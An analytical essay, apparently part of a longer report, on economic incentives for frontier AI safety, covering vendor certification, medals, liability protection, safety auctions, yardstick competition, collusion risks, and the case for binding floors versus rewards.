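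California's March 2026 order, N-5-26, is closer to a certificate. It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors, which the state "may" then use in contracting, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Vendors would attest to their policies on illegal content, bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech, and explain their safeguards, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). It is unclear whether any state contract has used these certifications. A vendor's own attestation is also weaker than outside verification, and the policies listed do not cover catastrophic risk.

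An April 2026 version of Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 would have required state agencies, rather than developers, to complete an impact assessment for AI systems the agencies acquire (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A well-documented system might pass such an assessment faster, but its developer would earn no more per sale.

### Medals and rankings

Recognition costs less than procurement, and Arbel thinks it may be at least as powerful. A "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" would go to perhaps three organisations a year at a White House ceremony, provided they published certain safety practices or tools. A public leaderboard would track which labs solved recognised safety problems first. Recognition raises a firm's revenue only indirectly, by attracting customers or the researchers that labs compete to hire.

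Arbel offers two precedents. One is the Baldrige award, which the US government created in 1987 to encourage better-quality goods and services. It carries no cash prize, but an analysis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated its benefits at roughly 820 times its costs. The other is a voluntary programme of the US workplace safety regulator, which gives participating worksites a flag and a listing on its website. Injury rates at these worksites are about 50 percent below their industries' averages.

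Neither figure is strong evidence of what a safety medal would do. The institute that commissioned the Baldrige analysis also runs the award, and the gains came mainly from operational improvements that firms have their own reasons to make. Worksites that joined the voluntary safety programme were probably safer than average already, so the programme may have caused only part of the difference in injuries.

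A lab can game a public ranking without faking anything. Arbel may be right that prestige, unlike tax credits, "cannot be reliably fabricated", because a lab cannot keep faking the technical achievement it takes to lead a ranking. But Arbel notes in the same article that many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general capability, so a lab can present progress in capability as progress in safety. Suppose a 10-point gain in capability adds 8 points to a lab's score, while an equally expensive 10-point gain in safety adds 2. A lab that wanted to lead the ranking would assign its next team to capability.

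Ranking labs by who solves a problem first also rewards speed and favours the labs with the most computing power. The medal is harder to win through speed and computing power, because judges can ask whether the work made systems safer. But the judges would depend partly on what labs chose to tell them, and a White House could favour its allies. Arbel's claim is most convincing for published techniques that other researchers can reproduce, and least convincing for a leaderboard of automated scores.

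### Protection in court

American states have shown more interest in protecting certified developers in lawsuits than in increasing their sales. A developer that loses fewer lawsuits keeps more of its revenue and may pay less for insurance.

California's SB 813 shows how much amendments can weaken this reward. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the bill's successive versions. An early version made certification an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its system was certified at the time. By May 2025, the bill instead created a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless it found evidence to the contrary. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "a shield against liability".

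The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 offers much less. An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The meaning is unclear, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. Because the wording refers to whether an audit took place, not whether its result was good, an audit that found serious problems might help the person suing.

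Under California's SB 813, the state will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Audits are voluntary, and the state does not endorse the systems that auditors examine. A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The 2025 version also let the state's attorney general revoke an auditor's status if a system it had certified caused significant harm, which would have given auditors a reason to be strict. In the final version, the grounds for suspending an auditor instead concern the auditor's own conduct and competence.

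BSA, a software industry group, opposed the bill. It argued that a state framework was premature while methods for auditing AI were still developing, and that the bill did too little to ensure that auditors were competent.

Connecticut's legislature passed a similar pilot in May 2026. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the model, the state will approve up to five verifiers, and developers whose systems pass will get a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in civil lawsuits. The AI auditing firm BABL AI notes that the pilot starts in July 2027 and has no approved verifiers yet. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

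The value of legal protection as a reward depends on how much a developer expects to pay in damages. A certificate that defeats half of all claims is worth $5 million to a developer that would otherwise pay $10 million, and $50 million to one that would otherwise pay $100 million. The certified developer whose system does the most compensable harm therefore gets the largest reward. Such a certificate also halves what a developer saves by preventing a further injury, which weakens its incentive to make its system safer than the certificate requires. SB 813 avoids most of this problem because it defeats no claims automatically, but this also gives developers little reason to seek an audit.

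Illinois will instead require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 to check whether they followed their own safety plans, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). Once every large developer has an audit, having one will no longer set a firm apart, so a government that wanted to reward safer firms would have to look at what the auditors found.

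### The cliff at the pass mark

Most of these schemes have a cliff, a point at which a small improvement earns the whole reward and beyond which further improvement earns nothing more. In the model from the first section, without any rule, firm A supplies 2 units of safety and firm B, whose costs are twice as high, supplies 1. Suppose a certificate requires 7.5 units and brings a sales advantage worth 30. A supplies exactly 7.5 units, because more safety would cost more than it would earn. B stays at 1 unit, because reaching 7.5 would cost it a net 42.

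Total safety is then 8.5 units, compared with 15 under a binding floor of 7.5. If the advantage rises to 43, both firms supply 7.5 units and the certificate has the same effect as the floor. In both cases, A supplies less than the 10 units it supplied under a per-unit reward. A certificate therefore works like an optional floor, and it gives a firm that cannot reach the pass mark no reason to move closer to it.

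Arbel's plan to update the criteria every six or twelve months would help, because a firm that expects a higher pass mark next year may start working toward it now. But if certifiers raise the mark whenever a leading firm improves, that firm has a reason to hide what it can do.

It would also help to have several levels of certificate. The government could offer a credit of 4 percent for a basic certificate, 7 percent for a better one and 10 percent for the best. With a power of −5, A's share against an uncertified rival would be about 55, 59 and 63 percent, so each level would bring in more sales. Firms would face three small jumps in sales instead of one large one, but certifiers would have to distinguish reliably between four grades of system instead of two.

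A reward could also rise continuously as safeguards improve. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a cap on the computing power available for high-stakes training runs, with developers needing permits for each run. Independent evaluators would help set a multiplier for each developer, and stronger safeguards would lower it. For a run that used 100 units of computing power, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, and one with a multiplier of 1.3 would need 130. If permits cost $1 million each, the safer developer would pay $50 million less than the other, and any further reduction in its multiplier would save it more.

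This scheme depends on a binding cap, so it combines a requirement with a reward. It rewards developers for safety by making powerful models cheaper for them to train, which could offset some of the safety gained.

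## Rewarding firms that are safer than their rivals

A certificate gives firms no reason to go beyond the pass mark, and a regulator that wants safer models has to decide how high to set the next mark. It can avoid part of this problem by comparing firms with each other. If the safer of two firms earns a bonus, each has a reason to try to be safer than the other. The standard then rises as firms improve, even if the regulator doesn't know how safe a model could be.

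Computer scientists, mostly at the University of Maryland, have developed a scheme of this kind for AI. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024; since revised) combines a minimum safety standard with a contest among the firms that meet it.

### How the auction works

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety score, a deadline for submitting models, a date when approved models can go on sale, and a premium for models that do better than others. The premium could be a tax credit or a faster review, like the one the FDA gives some important drugs.
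2. Each firm decides how much to spend on making its model safer, without knowing what its rivals will spend, and submits the model.
3. The regulator tests the models on its own data and bars those below the minimum from the market.
4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random.
5. The safer model in each pair earns the premium. Both models can go on sale.

Suppose the minimum is 70 and five firms submit models that score 60, 72, 80, 85 and 91. The regulator rejects the first and might pair the models that scored 72 and 80, and those that scored 85 and 91. The models that scored 80 and 91 then earn the premium, and the one that scored 85 does not, although it is safer than one of the winners. Random pairing would match the two safest models a third of the time.

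Bornstein and colleagues suggest two ways to make this fairer. The regulator could repeat the draw many times and pay each firm a share of the premium equal to its share of wins. Or it could skip the draw and pay by rank, so that a middle-ranked firm would get half the premium.

The scheme is an all-pay auction, in which every entrant pays its bid whether or not it wins, whereas the losers in an ordinary auction keep their money. Each firm's bid is the amount it spends on safety. This money goes to staff, data and computing power rather than to the regulator, and a losing firm cannot recover it. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) had already modelled the race to build general AI as an all-pay contest in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, so the scheme in effect adds a contest over safety to the one over capability.

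### What each firm would spend

Let *p* be the cost of just reaching the minimum score. Bornstein and colleagues prove that if there is a minimum but no premium, every firm that takes part spends exactly *p*, because spending more would make its model safer but earn it nothing. A firm stays out if its model is worth less than *p* to it on the market.

Now add a premium that is worth *v* to a particular firm. This value can differ between firms, because a faster review, for example, is worth more to a firm with a big launch waiting. The firm's best choice is to spend

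*p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz*,

where *F(z)* is the share of firms that value the premium at less than *z*.

Firms that value the premium more spend more, so *F(v)* is also the firm's chance of beating a random rival, and *vF(v)* is the premium it wins on average. The firm keeps the part given by the integral as profit and spends the rest on safety above the minimum.

A firm that places no value on the premium spends *p*. A firm that values the premium slightly more spends a little extra to overtake the firms below it, up to the point where the last dollar raises its expected winnings by a dollar. Adding up these increases as the value rises from zero to *v* gives the formula. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can do better by changing its spending if the others don't change theirs.

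For example, suppose *p* is 0.40 and firms' values for the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. (Bornstein and colleagues scale all amounts so that the most a firm could gain from selling its model and winning the premium is 1.) A firm with *v* = 0.3 beats 60 percent of its rivals, so it can expect to win 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The integral is 0.09, so the firm spends 0.40 + 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.49.

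| Value of the premium to the firm | Chance of winning | Expected premium | Extra spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Average of all firms | 50% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.483 |

In this example, half of the expected premium pays for extra safety and the other half is profit, which can draw in firms that would otherwise stay out. A firm that expects to earn 0.35 from selling its model would not pay 0.40 to reach the minimum. If it also values the premium at 0.3, it expects to receive 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53 for spending 0.49, so it takes part. But it loses 0.14 if its rival is safer.

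Bornstein and colleagues count this higher participation as a benefit. But they assume that a firm that stays out cannot sell its model, so higher participation adds models to the market rather than bringing models already on sale under supervision. All of them meet the minimum, but if each carries some risk to the public, the total risk could still go up.

The auction also does little to improve the least safe models on sale. A firm that barely values the premium spends barely more than the 0.40 it would spend without the auction. In the first section's example, nearly all the remaining risk of disaster came from the less safe firm. When risk is concentrated like that, the rise in average spending from 0.40 to 0.483 overstates how effective the auction is.

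### How large the premium has to be

A firm's extra spending cannot exceed *v*, because no firm would pay more for a chance at the premium than the premium is worth to it. A small premium therefore adds little safety. If firms valued the premium at between 0 and 0.05 instead of between 0 and 0.5, average spending in the example would be 0.408, only 2 percent above the minimum.

In an example from Bornstein and colleagues, selling a new version of Google's Gemini is worth $3 billion and the premium is a $10,000 tax credit. A firm would spend at most $10,000 more on safety to win that credit. In their simulations, the premium is worth on average a third as much as the right to sell the model, which would be about $1 billion for a $3 billion model.

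A government might find it easier to offer a premium of that size as a faster review than as cash, since speeding up a review costs taxpayers little. But reviewers would then have less time to find problems in the winning model.

With a cash reward, the government gets more safety per dollar of premium than in the example above, although some firms will still spend almost nothing beyond the minimum. The formula assumes that firms value the prize differently, but a $10 million tax credit is worth about $10 million to every firm that can use it. When all firms value the prize equally, there is no stable amount to spend, because a rival could always beat it by spending slightly more. In the standard result for two such firms, each spends a random amount between zero and the full value of the prize, and the average is half. Together they would spend an average of $10 million on extra safety to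 win a $10 million credit.

### Simulations and image classifiers

Bornstein and colleagues tested their formula in 100,000 simulated contests between two firms. They raised and lowered one firm's spending by up to half while the other kept to the formula, and the firm that deviated always did worse. They also calculated that the auction increases average spending by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with a minimum score alone.

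Both gains depend on how much it costs to reach the minimum. When firms' total values are spread evenly, the formula gives an average spending increase of about 19 percent if *p* is 0.25, but only 10 percent if *p* is 0.75. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum is very cheap to reach, because nearly every firm takes part anyway, and when it is very expensive, because almost no firm does.

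The 20 percent increase is in spending, not safety. *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*, a version of the paper listed by the ICLR machine learning conference, describes it as a boost to "compliance rates", a phrase that is easy to misread. If the cost of safety rises with the square of the safety level, as in the first section's model, 20 percent more spending produces less than 10 percent more safety.

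The other experiment used real AI models but no auction. The theory assumes that a safer model always costs more, and Bornstein and colleagues looked for this pattern in image classifiers that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their fairness score measured how much the classifiers' error patterns differed between racial groups, with a lower score meaning a smaller gap. As they raised the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent, the score fell from 22.55 to 9.38.

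They treated extra minority data as the cost, so the classifiers did become fairer as the cost rose. The gains were uneven, however. Going from 5 to 10 percent barely changed the score, while going from 10 to 15 percent cut it by more than three points. Once the two groups are equally represented, buying more data from only one of them would presumably make the classifier less fair.

Neither exercise provides much evidence about frontier AI. The simulated firms followed the formula because the researchers programmed them to, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how a real company would respond. The classifiers were small by current standards, and their fairness is easier to measure than, say, whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Adding data on underrepresented groups is also a much simpler fix than anything a lab could buy to prevent a model from pursuing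 its own goals.

### Scores, costs and test data

The regulator has to reduce each model's safety to one number, and it is doubtful whether any such number would be credible for a frontier model. Even if each part of the score were accurate, the weights could decide the winner. Suppose privacy and refusal to help with weapons each count for half. A model that scores 90 on privacy and 50 on weapons gets 70 overall and beats one that scores 60 and 75, although most people would probably worry more about weapons.

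Bornstein and colleagues reply that such scoring already happens. They cite the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The index averages experts' judgments on matters such as safety benchmarks, resistance to attack and preparedness for extreme risks. But much of it concerns how companies behave, so a regulator using it would partly be comparing companies' processes rather than the models they had submitted.

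They also argue that the auction can work with grades. A regulator could clear every model that passes, grade each one high, medium or low, and then compare the grades. This would make scoring easier, but many pairs of models would tie, and, as with a certificate, rewards would jump at each threshold.

The assumption that safety rises with spending is a strong one because every firm in the model has the same cost curve, so a firm that spends more than its rival is always safer. In reality, a lab with better researchers might reach a higher safety score for less money. It could then win the premium with little effort, while a rival that expected to lose would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

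A lab could do well partly by making its models more capable, as with Arbel's leaderboard. As evidence that safety costs money, Bornstein and colleagues cite studies in which larger models, or models given more computing power for each answer, resisted attacks better, but labs already pay for both.

The auction also requires honest test data. Firms and the regulator have to draw their data from the same source, so that a firm can predict how its model will score. Bornstein and colleagues leave the testing procedure for future work, but suggest that the regulator could get access to the model, or that firms could hand over some of their own data, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep them truthful.

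In the model, errors in testing weaken the incentive. Suppose the regulator picks the wrong winner in one pair out of five. The best firm then wins 80 percent of the time and the worst wins 20 percent, so being safer raises a firm's chance of winning by 60 percent as much as before. Extra spending also falls to 60 percent of its previous level. The firm with *v* = 0.3 would spend 0.054 above the minimum instead of 0.09, while the regulator would pay out just as many premiums.

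The University of Maryland's article about the project, *Harnessing Market Forces* (2025), acknowledges that the auction cannot run until a government sets up a regulator and researchers develop methods for evaluating safety. Evaluators have since tested many more models, but no regulator has the kind of single score the auction needs.

### A contest with few entrants

The formula does not depend on the number of rivals because each model faces one random opponent. A firm's chance of winning is the same in a field of four as in a field of forty, which suits an industry with few frontier developers.

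However, the formula assumes that firms do not know how much their rivals value the premium, but frontier developers publish test results, hire each other's staff and can try each other's models. If a leading lab knows that its only serious rival will score about 75, it has little reason to aim for 90. If the rival knows that it will lose, it will aim for 70. And if only one firm clears the minimum, there is no rival to compare it with.

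Repeating the auction creates another problem. Bornstein and colleagues would let firms submit improved versions of a model to later auctions, where they could win the premium again. They observe that a firm would then have a reason to enter a half-finished model, because it might get lucky and would lose nothing more if it didn't win the premium. They suggest limiting the number of entries or the number of auctions in a year.

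### Yardstick competition

Economists proposed paying firms according to how they compare with their peers long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, dealt with monopolies such as local utilities. If a regulator sets a utility's price to cover its costs, the utility has little reason to reduce them, because its price will fall too. Shleifer proposed basing each utility's price on the costs of similar utilities elsewhere.

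Suppose three utilities have costs of $8, $9 and $10 per unit, and the regulator sets each one's price at the average cost of the other two. The lowest-cost utility can charge $9.50 and earns $1.50 per unit. The middle one charges $9 and breaks even. The highest-cost utility can charge only $8.50 and loses $1.50 per unit. A utility that cuts its unit cost by a dollar keeps the whole dollar, because its own costs do not affect its price. Shleifer shows that identical firms under such a scheme would each cut costs by the amount that is best for society.

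The United States had recently done something similar with hospitals. In 1983 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals a flat rate for each admission, based on the national average cost of treating the patient's condition. Tangerås (2002) recounts in *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* that critics feared hospitals would save money by discharging patients too early. The average stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, but a 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence that care had got worse.

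The main attraction of both Shleifer's yardstick and the AI auction is that the regulator learns what is possible from the firms themselves. It does not need to know how cheaply a utility could run or how safe a lab could make its model. Comparing firms also cancels out whatever affects all of them. If someone discovers an attack that works on every model, all the scores will fall, but the safer model in each pair may still win.

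Comparing firms' safety can also be easier than measuring it. Lazear and Rosen (1981) studied employers who find it costly to monitor how hard people work, and found that paying workers by rank, as when executives compete for a top job, is often efficient. An employer who uses ranks has to know who did better but not by how much. Similarly, a regulator might be able to tell that one model is safer than another without being able to measure the difference, which it would have to do to reward firms per unit of safety.

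The comparison only works if the firms are alike, or if the regulator can see how they differ and adjust for it, as Shleifer's method allows. Medicare, for example, adjusts its rates for local wages and for whether a hospital is urban or rural. AI regulators would have to make similar adjustments. A chatbot that only answers questions has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent that can use a computer and spend money, so it could be rated safer than the agent even if its developer had been less careful.

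Utilities report their costs in accounts that a regulator can check, but nobody keeps comparable accounts of safety. AI developers also compete for customers, unlike utilities in different regions, so a premium paid to one developer may help it take business from another. *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition* (Yang and Zentefis, 2023) extends the yardstick to firms that compete in one market. In its scheme, the regulator caps each firm's price according to its rivals' prices and adds taxes or subsidies. The results concern prices, though, and would not carry over directly to safety.

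Tangerås describes a bonus that may cost the government nothing. Suppose two hospitals face similar conditions, and the regulator offers a bonus to either one that performs well while the other performs badly. Neither wants to fall behind, so when conditions allow, both perform well and neither collects the bonus. In Bornstein and colleagues' auction, one firm in each pair always receives a premium, even if the two models are almost equally safe. A regulator could save money by paying only when the gap is large, but it would also pay nothing when both firms did the minimum, and it would need another way to tell whether they could have done better.

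Both schemes can discourage firms from helping each other. If a utility finds a cheaper method and others copy it, their costs fall, and so does the price the first utility can charge. A lab that publishes a new safety technique would likewise improve its rivals' chances of winning the premium. This is a serious drawback for safety research, whose value depends largely on other labs using it. The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead require firms to publish what they find. A regulator could combine the two approaches by raising a lab's score when rivals adopt its techniques.

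### Firms that agree not to compete

Any reward for beating rivals gives firms a reason to agree not to compete for it. In the worked example, the firm with *v* = 0.3 makes an average profit of 0.09 from the contest for the premium. If all the firms agreed to spend only 0.40 and the regulator broke ties by tossing a coin, that firm would win half the time at no extra cost, for an average profit of 0.15. Every firm that values the premium at less than 0.5 would gain from such an agreement.

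A firm could gain even more by breaking the agreement, because spending slightly more than 0.40 would win it the whole premium. If the auction took place only once, that temptation might prevent collusion. But if the same few firms met every year, they could punish a firm that cheated by competing hard the next time.

European carmakers made an agreement of this kind even without a premium to share. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for restricting competition on emissions cleaning in new diesel cars, an arrangement in which Daimler also took part, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen for emissions technology* (2021) reports that the companies agreed at frequent technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 not to compete on cleaning exhaust better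 than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

The case closely resembles the AI auction because the auction is supposed to encourage companies to do better than the minimum, and these companies colluded not to. They did so at meetings about technical development, which can be legitimate. AI developers have good reasons to meet and discuss safety, and a regulator that wanted them to share research could not simply forbid such meetings.

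Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that the Commission presented the case as an example of how competition law can support environmental goals. The fines may deter similar agreements, but they came almost seven years after the meetings ended. In the auction, firms that colluded would still have to meet the minimum safety score, but the government would get nothing for the premium it paid.

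## The case for binding rules or liability instead

In a safety auction, the public can count only on the minimum score. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk would make that minimum binding on every firm, with or without a reward. Others would make firms pay for the harm they cause and let each firm decide how careful to be.

Supporters of a binding minimum safety standard argue that nobody can undo a catastrophe, and that its victims may include people who never used the product. Under a revenue tie, a firm that finds compliance too expensive can forgo the reward and carry on as before. A regulator with the power to block releases removes that option. A rule that binds every lab also removes the pressure to ship before rivals do. Supporters say such a rule need not wait for safety science to mature. They point out that regulators demanded evidence of safety from aircraft makers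 and drug companies before the methods for producing it were mature, and that the demand helped to develop those methods.

### When a floor beats a price

Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares ordering a firm to produce a set amount of something with paying it a set price. If the regulator knew everything, the choice would not matter, because it could either order the right amount or set the price at which the firm would choose that amount. The two differ when the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs, because fixing the price leaves the amount uncertain, while fixing the amount leaves the cost uncertain.

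Suppose a firm's safety costs are equally likely to be high or low, and the regulator must act before knowing which. Supplying *s* units of safety costs *s²/2 + 4s* if costs are high and *s²/2* if they are low. With a reward of 12 per unit, the firm supplies 8 units if costs are high and 12 if they are low. With a floor of 10 units, it supplies 10 in both cases.

If every unit of safety prevents harm worth 12, the reward is better than the floor by 2 on average, because the firm supplies more safety when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. In a second case, 10 units are enough to prevent a disaster, further units add nothing, and each unit short of 10 causes damage of 50.

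| | Units if costs are high | Units if costs are low | Average spending on safety | Average damage | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 12 per unit | 8 | 12 | 68 | 50 | 118 |
| Reward of 14 per unit | 10 | 14 | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| Floor of 10 units | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The regulator can prevent the damage by raising the reward to 14, but the firm then supplies four useless units whenever costs are low. No single reward per unit does as well as the floor.

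Weitzman derived a general formula for cases without a sharp threshold. Let *c* be how fast the cost of the last unit rises as the firm supplies more, *b* how fast the benefit of the last unit falls, and *σ²* the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. The average advantage of a price over a fixed amount is approximately

*σ²(c − b) / 2c²*.

In the example where every unit prevents the same harm, *σ²* is 4, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the advantage is 2. If *b* were 5, the price would be worse by 8. For a given *c*, a price can be better by only a limited amount but worse by any amount. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price and getting too few would be a disaster.

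Uncertainty about how much harm safety prevents does not appear in the formula, because it affects both methods equally unless the uncertain benefits are linked to the uncertain costs. They may be linked, since an AI agent that can act freely has more ways to cause harm and more behaviour to test, so the systems that are hardest to make safe may also be the most dangerous. If so, a firm paid per unit of safety would cut back where safety mattered most, which favours a required minimum.

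A price also shifts work to whichever firms turn out to have low costs, and Weitzman shows that this benefit grows with the number of firms whose costs are unrelated. With *b* at 5, ten such firms would turn the price's disadvantage of 8 into an advantage of 1, but the disadvantage would still be 8 if all ten firms' costs rose and fell together. Frontier AI firms are few and use similar chips and methods, so an unexpected difficulty would probably raise costs for all of them.

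It is harder to say whether AI safety has a steep threshold, and nobody has measured the curves. For ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, a little more safety probably helps a little at every level, which favours a price. Severe risks may be more like the first section's example, in which each unit of safety halved the chance of disaster. The first unit removes half the original risk, and the tenth removes about a thousandth of it. The benefit of another unit therefore falls steeply at first and hardly at all later, which favours a floor at low levels of safety and a reward at higher ones.

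A minimum safety requirement can also become outdated. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that a rule requiring audits only for models above a fixed size could miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. Regulators would have to update the requirement often, but AI develops faster than they usually work.

### Developers who think their models are safe

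Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) give another reason for binding rules in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer may sincerely think its system is safer than the rest of society does. In their economic model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited number of users to learn about its harms, then decide whether to release it widely. Because the developer bears little of the harm to others and expects less harm than society does, it tests on too many people and releases some systems that do more harm than good.

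The government could solve this by charging the developer for whatever harm occurred if everyone agreed about the risk, but the charge deters less when the developer thinks harm is less likely than society does. Suppose a release would earn a developer $100 million, and society puts the chance of a $10 billion disaster at 1.5 percent, an expected loss of $150 million. A developer that puts the chance at 0.5 percent expects to pay only $50 million, so it goes ahead.

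An advance tax based on society's estimate would stop that release. But it would not get the size of the trial right, because developers with different beliefs would respond to the same tax rate by testing on different numbers of people. The regulator could adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs if it knew them, but developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that, in their model, a two-stage rule achieves the best outcome without the regulator needing to know what developers believe. When there is little uncertainty about harm, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it first allows a trial with a capped number of people, then uses the results to approve or block a wider release.

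A large enough subsidy could do the same if it were paid only to developers that chose the right size of trial. That would technically be a revenue tie, but the regulator would have to work out the right size first, as it would for a rule. The result also assumes that society's estimate of the risk is correct. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful systems, and its authority would make the mistake harder to avoid.

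Developers sometimes run limited trials without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. They argue for a rule on the grounds that developers will not run such trials as often, or as cautiously, as society would want.

### A weak floor on the wrong firm

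A safety floor can also make products less safe if the regulator imposes it on the wrong firm. AI products often pass through several companies, and *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two of them. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two firms agree how to split the revenue, then the developer sets the model's level of safety, and the specialist can raise it further.

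In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, each firm receives half the revenue from a unit of safety but pays the full cost of adding it. Each firm therefore adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety level to 0.5.

Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.49. This rule lowers the product's final safety from 0.5 to 0.49. Without the rule, if the developer added nothing, the specialist would stop at 0.25. Under the rule, the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it adds nothing and leaves all the work to the specialist.

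| | Added by the developer | Added by the specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger. With an equal revenue split, any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist alone lowers final safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will backfire under any fixed split that gives both firms part of the revenue. In an example with three specialists, where the firms also choose how well each product performs, a floor for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

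Strong floors for both firms have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe as without a rule, and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms could not achieve this by agreement alone. Once the developer had brought the model to 0.5, the specialist would earn about 0.31 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5. A binding rule makes the promise credible, so both firms would be willing to pay for one. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

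A revenue tie can create the same problem if the reward depends on the safety of the finished product. Suppose the government replaces the floor with a bonus for the specialist if the product reaches 0.49. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist earns 0.063 by stopping at 0.25, or 0.005 plus the bonus by reaching 0.49. A bonus worth about 12 percent of the product's revenue is enough to make the specialist do all the work, so the developer can again add nothing, and the government would be paying for a slightly less safe product.

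A reward per unit does not backfire in this way. If the government paid 0.5 for each unit of final safety and the firms shared the money equally, each would add 0.375 and the product would reach 0.75. But each firm would still receive only half the benefit of its own work. Paying each firm for the safety it adds would be better, if a regulator could tell their contributions apart.

Tsoy also models a provider and businesses that adapt its AI, but finds that a floor does not backfire. A floor that the businesses already exceed changes nothing, and a stricter one never makes the provider invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the simpler way Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms split the revenue before the developer does any safety work, so a developer that does little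 keeps its share. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so it earns less if it leaves more of the work to its customers.

Real contracts vary. A provider that sets a new price for each new model is closer to Tsoy's provider, while a developer with a long-term revenue-sharing agreement is closer to the developer that can leave the work to its partner.

Tsoy's results also suggest that a subsidy can go to the wrong firm. While the businesses are still adding safety, subsidizing the provider may only lead the businesses to do less, leaving total safety unchanged, whereas subsidizing the businesses would raise it. Once the provider does so much that the businesses add nothing, only a subsidy for the provider helps. A minimum safety requirement for the provider may also lead the businesses to cut back as the provider does more, though total safety does not fall.

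Tax credits for AI labs mostly subsidize the provider, so for ordinary mistakes they could partly replace work customers were already doing. Neither Tsoy's model nor Laufer and colleagues' is a good guide to catastrophes, because Tsoy leaves them out and assumes perfect enforcement, while Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for every unit of safety.

### Which duties are binding

As of December 2026, few governments require frontier AI models to reach a particular level of safety before release. The main binding rules in Europe and California specify what developers must do and disclose, and US federal commitments are voluntary.

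| Measure | Status | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Meet safety requirements and show this before sale | Delayed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | Since January 2026 |
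| White House Accord | Voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, come closest to a minimum standard. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to dates that depend on the type of system.

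SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. But each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state cannot block the release of a model for being too risky. A developer could comply with the law and still release a model that its own safety staff considered dangerous, if its framework allowed the release.

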